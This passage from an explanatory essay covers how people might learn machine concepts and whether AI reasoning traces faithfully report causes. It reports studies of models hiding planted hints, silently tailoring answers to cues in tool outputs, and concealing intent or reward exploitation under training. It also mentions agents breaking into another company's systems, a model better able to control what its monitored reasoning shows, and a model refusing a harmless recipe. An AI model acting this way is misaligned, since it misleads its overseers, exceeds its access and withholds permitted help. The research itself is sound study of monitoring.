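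The players saw only positions and good moves, with no names or definitions for the concepts. Chess coaches often teach this way too. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, and without it White would be lost. White could then give up the queen, worth 9 points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together.

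In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster could explain in ordinary chess terms what the first move protected and prevented, but called the later pawn move "not natural". His score on this concept's puzzles rose from zero out of four to two out of four. Schut and colleagues admit it isn't immediately clear what the examples have in common.

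If the players did learn the concepts, they gained mostly tacit knowledge. A champion may now find such moves more often and give a reason for each, but he has no rule to pass on to a student. The chess study did not produce the explicit knowledge that Kambhampati wanted.

### Inventing a word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose that people coin new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts, just as people coined "doomscrolling" for a habit that used to take a sentence to describe. A good word is general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. It can also be combined with other words, so someone could ask for more or less of a concept, or for the concept together with something else.

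Hewitt and colleagues also think a new word would reduce confirmation bias. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a language model that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". People may assume from the name that the unit responds to what they mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would call it sentiment_M, where M stands for machine, to remind people that the model's concept may differ from theirs. For the same reason, the feature for entertainment franchises would be labelled superheroes_M.

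Researchers can add a word to a language model by adding one embedding. In the first paper, the language model Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers. The researchers then trained the embedding of a new word, good_M, to favour the highest-scoring answers over the lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good_M", Gemma wrote an effusive one, but when they asked for one that was "extremely not good_M", it refused on the grounds that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Gemma had often given refusals its lowest scores, so the word did partly reflect how it scored answers. The effect on the scores was modest, with the two kinds of answer averaging 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

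Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly in October of the same year. It has three steps:

1. Researchers add a new word to prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer" and pair them with answers that show the concept. Training changes only the new word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.
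2. They ask the model what the word means. For a word trained on wrong answers, it described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".
3. They replace the word in the prompt with this description and check whether the model still behaves the same way.

In the table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is behaviour that matches the training examples. Another model wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's replies to 12 questions about the word.

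| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The third step tests how a description affects the model, not how well it informs a person. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, but it instructed the model to reply with random words, strings of characters and misspellings. The researchers had made the training examples by asking for factually wrong or otherwise flawed answers. Gibberish presumably counts as very wrong, so the description passed easily, but it would give a person a poor idea of the examples.

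### "Give me a lack answer"

Some descriptions affect models in a way that makes no sense to people. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word they had trained on single-sentence answers, and it included "lack". When they then added "Give me a lack answer" to the end of ordinary questions, Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

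The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. A person could memorise that "lack" makes these models answer briefly, but would have no reason to expect it and couldn't guess which other words do the same. So readers can't assume that words in the models' descriptions of themselves have their usual meaning, even when the descriptions pass the test.

Other synonyms may be left over from how training started. The researchers started training the word that made Gemma use "like" often from the embedding of "single". Gemma's synonyms for that word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which had almost no effect.

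People chose nearly all the concepts in these experiments and could already describe them in English. The concept closest to a machine's own was an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a standard answer to the same question. Gemma produced such answers 66.7% of the time with the new word, compared with 28.1% when it saw five examples instead. This shows that a model can learn another model's preference from a word. Neither paper tested whether people could learn what any of the new words meant.

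### Do people need new words?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people may always be able to describe an unfamiliar idea at length with existing words, but argue that new words are still needed because such descriptions would be too clumsy to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to name a concept that people already understand and use often, but it doesn't show that a name helps them understand it in the first place. Hewitt and colleagues themselves say that being able to refer to a concept is different from knowing what it means.

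Their later results partly support the objection, because long descriptions in ordinary English worked almost as well as the new words on average. But most of those concepts began as English instructions. The chess concepts are a harder test, and the researchers struggled to describe them without oversimplifying. Existing vocabulary is probably less of a limitation in the nursing home case than in the queen sacrifice.

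A second objection is that models' concepts will converge with people's as models grow, since larger models already write and reason more like people. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people will never see the patterns in adversarial examples, and that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still drastically change a model's answer. They also expect the gap to widen as systems outperform people, because people by definition don't know how to do what those systems do.

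The last point doesn't necessarily follow. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman performance: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. A program that wins by calculating further ahead could use only familiar concepts. The prediction that human and model concepts will converge isn't well supported either. The evidence for convergence mostly compares models with one another, and in the chess probes, human concepts were harder to detect in the layers closest to the decision. Both sides are guessing about future models, but a hospital has to explain the model it has now.

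### Who could learn this way?

Schut and colleagues chose champions because they suspected that only people at the limit of human knowledge could learn these concepts. They drew on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best when a task is just beyond what they can do alone. The champions spent a long time on each puzzle and saw a strong answer to every one, but they still missed more than half of the final puzzles.

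A patient has only one diagnosis to understand, no training in reading scans and no series of similar cases to practise on. A claimant who has been refused a benefit is in the same position. If an office showed her a dozen refused claims and told her that hers was similar, she would have nothing definite to dispute. Lawyers do argue from earlier cases, but courts normally give reasons for their decisions.

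A radiologist could try to learn a model's concepts by studying a few hundred X-rays it had flagged. But this is riskier than learning from AlphaZero, which plays better than any person, so a player who copies it will usually improve. A doctor who learns to agree with a medical model may learn its faults too. If a skin cancer model relies on surgical ink, for example, a dermatologist could learn to spot ink. She would need confirmed diagnoses to tell whether she had learned something about the disease, and these can take months to arrive or depend on how the hospital treated the patient. Even if she had learned something about the disease, she might not be able to explain it to the patient.

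Outside games, engineers may have the best chance of learning a model's concepts. An engineer who wants to understand the random-looking radio circuits already knows the physics, and she can change one square of metal at a time and simulate the effect. She also has a reason to spend weeks on it, because a principle learned from one circuit might help her design the next.

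## Can a user rely on a model's own account of its reasoning?

A patient who can't spend weeks learning a language model's concepts might ask the model to explain itself. The reply is in ordinary words, which seems to remove the vocabulary mismatch. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought.

A reader has to ask whether she can follow a model's explanation and whether it reports what caused the answer. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not report what caused its answer.

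### Traces that train models well and read badly

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of trace for questions about events that overlap in time. For example, if Ana worked at a bank from 2001 to 2003 and lived in Oslo from 2000 to 2009, where did she live while she worked at the bank? The four kinds were:

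- raw traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, kept only where its answer was right
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words, written by another language model, GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the raw trace and the answer
- short, correct traces that a conventional program made by picking out the relevant facts

The researchers trained four small language models further on each kind. Raw traces led to the most accurate answers in three of the four models, while the program's correct traces were among the least helpful.

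They also asked people to rate the traces from 1 to 5. Each group of 25 saw one kind of trace for the same five questions. (The paper gives the total as both 100 and 125, but four groups of 25 make 100. It also calls the ratings medians, though figures such as 3.46 look like averages.)

| | Raw traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
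| Agreed with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The raw traces were the hardest to follow, even on questions that need only one or two facts. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should produce explanations for users separately from the traces used in training.

The study uses "faithfulness" to mean whether the reasoning had gaps and agreed with the facts. These ratings don't measure whether the reasoning reported what caused an answer. Participants gave the program's traces 4.86 for helping them understand why the model reached its answer, the highest rating of any kind. But the program had built those traces directly from the facts, so they didn't describe any language model's reasoning.

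### Planting a hint

To test whether a trace leaves out a cause, researchers can add one themselves:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, for example B.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the model switches to D, they count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

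When a hint changes a model's answers, the faithfulness rate is the share of those answers whose reasoning traces acknowledge the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic found a rate of 25% for its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, which changed 10,276 answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall faithfulness rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models weren't consistently more faithful.

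This doesn't show that models have become more honest since Anthropic's study. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier score. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, or the model had changed. He also had a second method of judging, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models:

| Hint | Claude as judge | Phrases and panel |
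|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The results for the professor hint differ so much because the methods count different things. The phrase search accepts any trace containing a phrase such as "the professor believes". Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, so a trace that mentioned the professor could still fail if it then argued for D on other grounds.

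Chance can also make a trace look unfaithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Young asked about 6,000 questions with the hint about an earlier answer and counted 650 changes to the hinted option. If one answer in ten changed at random, and a third of those changes landed on the hinted option, about 200 of the 650 would have had nothing to do with the hint. Young chose settings that make answers more repeatable, so the number of chance changes is probably smaller, but he ran each question only once without a hint.

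Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether river B is longer than river A. If it supports each answer with a different line of argument, at least one argument was probably made to fit the answer. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

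### Preferences in emails and notes

An AI assistant can also find hints in documents it opens. Suppose a hospital's assistant reads a consultant's emails, which show that he likes to send patients home early. It then recommends discharging a patient, and its reasoning trace lists only the patient's blood pressure and urea, without mentioning the emails.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models for this kind of omission, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The questions had two defensible sides, such as whether a county should accept Afghan refugees. The user's preference appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. In each place, it was either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw material such as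 emails.

The trace had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention it. All 15 models did this less often when the preference came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer it. The difference between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

Gema and colleagues also calculated how often models tailored their answers silently:

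silent tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose traces state the decision)

If half of the answers follow the user's preference and 40% of their traces state the decision to do so, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) count as silent tailoring. Silent tailoring was between 3 and 21 percentage points more common when the preference came from a tool. Some of these answers may have matched the preference by chance, since there were only two sides.

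Asking models to name their sources did not reliably reduce the difference between messages and tools, which fell in seven models but rose in four. In four of those seven, it fell mainly because the models more often silently tailored their answers to preferences in the user's message.

Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then tried to detect tailoring from the transcripts. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reading the trace as well as the answer raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and made no clear difference when it came from a tool. The trace slightly helped a weaker monitor in every condition.

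### Which representations can a model put into words?

A model's account of its reasoning may leave out a cause because the relevant representation isn't available to the part of its computation that produces reports. Gurnee and colleagues studied this, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each word in the model's vocabulary, they looked for a direction in the model's activations that makes it more likely to use that word now or later.

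They first measured how a small change in the activations h at a middle layer affects the activations at the last layer, and averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Another set of weights, W, normally turns the last layer's activations into a score for each word. Leaving out a rescaling step, the researchers could therefore score the words for a middle layer with

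W J h

Averaging separates what the model could talk about in many situations from what it is about to write. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared among the top words at successive layers.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these directions affect the model's reports by asking it to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a part made of a few word directions, which held about 6 to 7% of the variation, and a remainder. They then replaced one part of the chosen item's representation with the matching part of another's, such as soccer's with rugby's. Replacing the word-direction part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

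The model can also use a property without making its name available. In one test, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the top words. When the researchers instead asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model read the same passage.

A model that has used the past tense may represent it in a form the model can report only because someone asked about it. Likewise, an explanation that a user requests after an answer may draw on representations that played no part in producing that answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* raises the related problem that asking for an explanation together with an answer may change how the model reaches the answer.

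The experiments show that much of what a model represents has little direct effect on what it can report, but they don't show that a model can explain only 6% of its reasoning. Variation in activations doesn't measure how important a representation is to an answer. The basic method also looks for single vocabulary items, so it can miss concepts that need a phrase, and it would work poorly for a concept like AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, for which there is no word.

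### Summaries in place of raw traces

Developers often show users a summary of a model's reasoning and keep the raw trace private. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons: competitors could use raw traces to train their own models, and a trace may contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

Users also benefit from summaries, which were much easier to follow and far less tiring to read than raw traces in the rating study. A doctor with a patient waiting would probably prefer a short summary to several pages of reasoning with false starts.

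But a summary can leave out an important line. Suppose that when a hint influences a model's answer, the trace includes a line acknowledging it 70% of the time, and the summary keeps that line 60% of the time. The user would then see the acknowledgment in 42% of cases (0.7 × 0.6). Bhambri and colleagues didn't test what their summaries left out, so the 60% is only a guess.

Final answers leave out even more than reasoning traces do. Using a simple keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. He interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that he had asked them to select one answer, which doesn't require mentioning the hint. A user who saw only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

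### Training for readable traces

Even researchers with access to raw traces may struggle to read them. Davies and Bearman describe models drifting away from standard English, and they discuss a report in which OpenAI printed plain-language "translations" beside its agents' reasoning. They recommend that developers publish a readability score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), separately from any faithfulness score.

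A developer could train a model to score well on this scale. The reader would gain a trace she could check, but the model might learn to write a tidy argument while reaching its answer another way. The model may also become less accurate, since tidy traces were worse training material than messy ones in Bhambri and colleagues' study. The study used models with at most eight billion parameters, trained to imitate finished traces, so its results may not apply to larger models that developers reward for readable reasoning.

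Penalising what a trace contains is riskier than rewarding clear language. If a developer lowers a model's score whenever its trace mentions following the professor, the model can avoid the penalty by ignoring him or by following him without saying so, but only ignoring him improves its answers. Davies and Bearman warn that such training can teach models to hide bad intentions instead of changing what they do. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't guarantee honest traces either. Young reports that when Anthropic's researchers used rewards that encouraged models to exploit hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

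Training a model's reports can also change its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the directions for related words from its activations. This suggests that some training on explanations can affect the reasoning behind them, though it doesn't show that training for readability would do the same.

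### What an imperfect trace can still show

A reasoning trace can be useful even if it is incomplete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict what it will do in a similar case. Explanations raised prediction accuracy for every model studied, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Reasoning traces gave the same overall result. But the predictors were language models, and people may get less out of the same text.

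What a trace mentions is usually better evidence than what it leaves out. Suppose a hint changes 20% of a model's answers, and the trace acknowledges it in 70% of those cases and never otherwise. An acknowledgement then settles the matter. If the trace doesn't mention the hint, the chance that it changed the answer falls from 20% to

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7%

At the 25% disclosure rate that Anthropic found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the probability that something improper influenced an answer would fall only to about 16% when the model mentions no such influence. A reader who treats that silence as proof would be wrong about one time in six.

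A trace is also more informative when the model can't reach the answer without it. Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 86 by writing 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then adds them to get 4,042. Researchers can change 282 to 292 and let the model continue. If the model answers 4,052, it was using that line. If it still answers 4,042, it may have worked out the product without the line or corrected the altered line.

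This test can reveal steps that the model doesn't use, but not a code hidden in the wording. To check for such a code, researchers can paraphrase the trace, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with their descriptions of activations. Davies and Bearman recommend using both tests along with planted hints, because no single test catches every way a trace can mislead.

Reasoning traces are particularly useful for finding misconduct that a model has no reason to hide. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its newer model GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, partly because Astra can more easily control what it writes there.

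A user can test whether something influenced an answer without relying on the trace, but only if they already suspect it. The doctor in the earlier example could remove the consultant's emails and ask again several times. If the assistant usually stops recommending discharge, the emails probably mattered, whatever explanation it gave.
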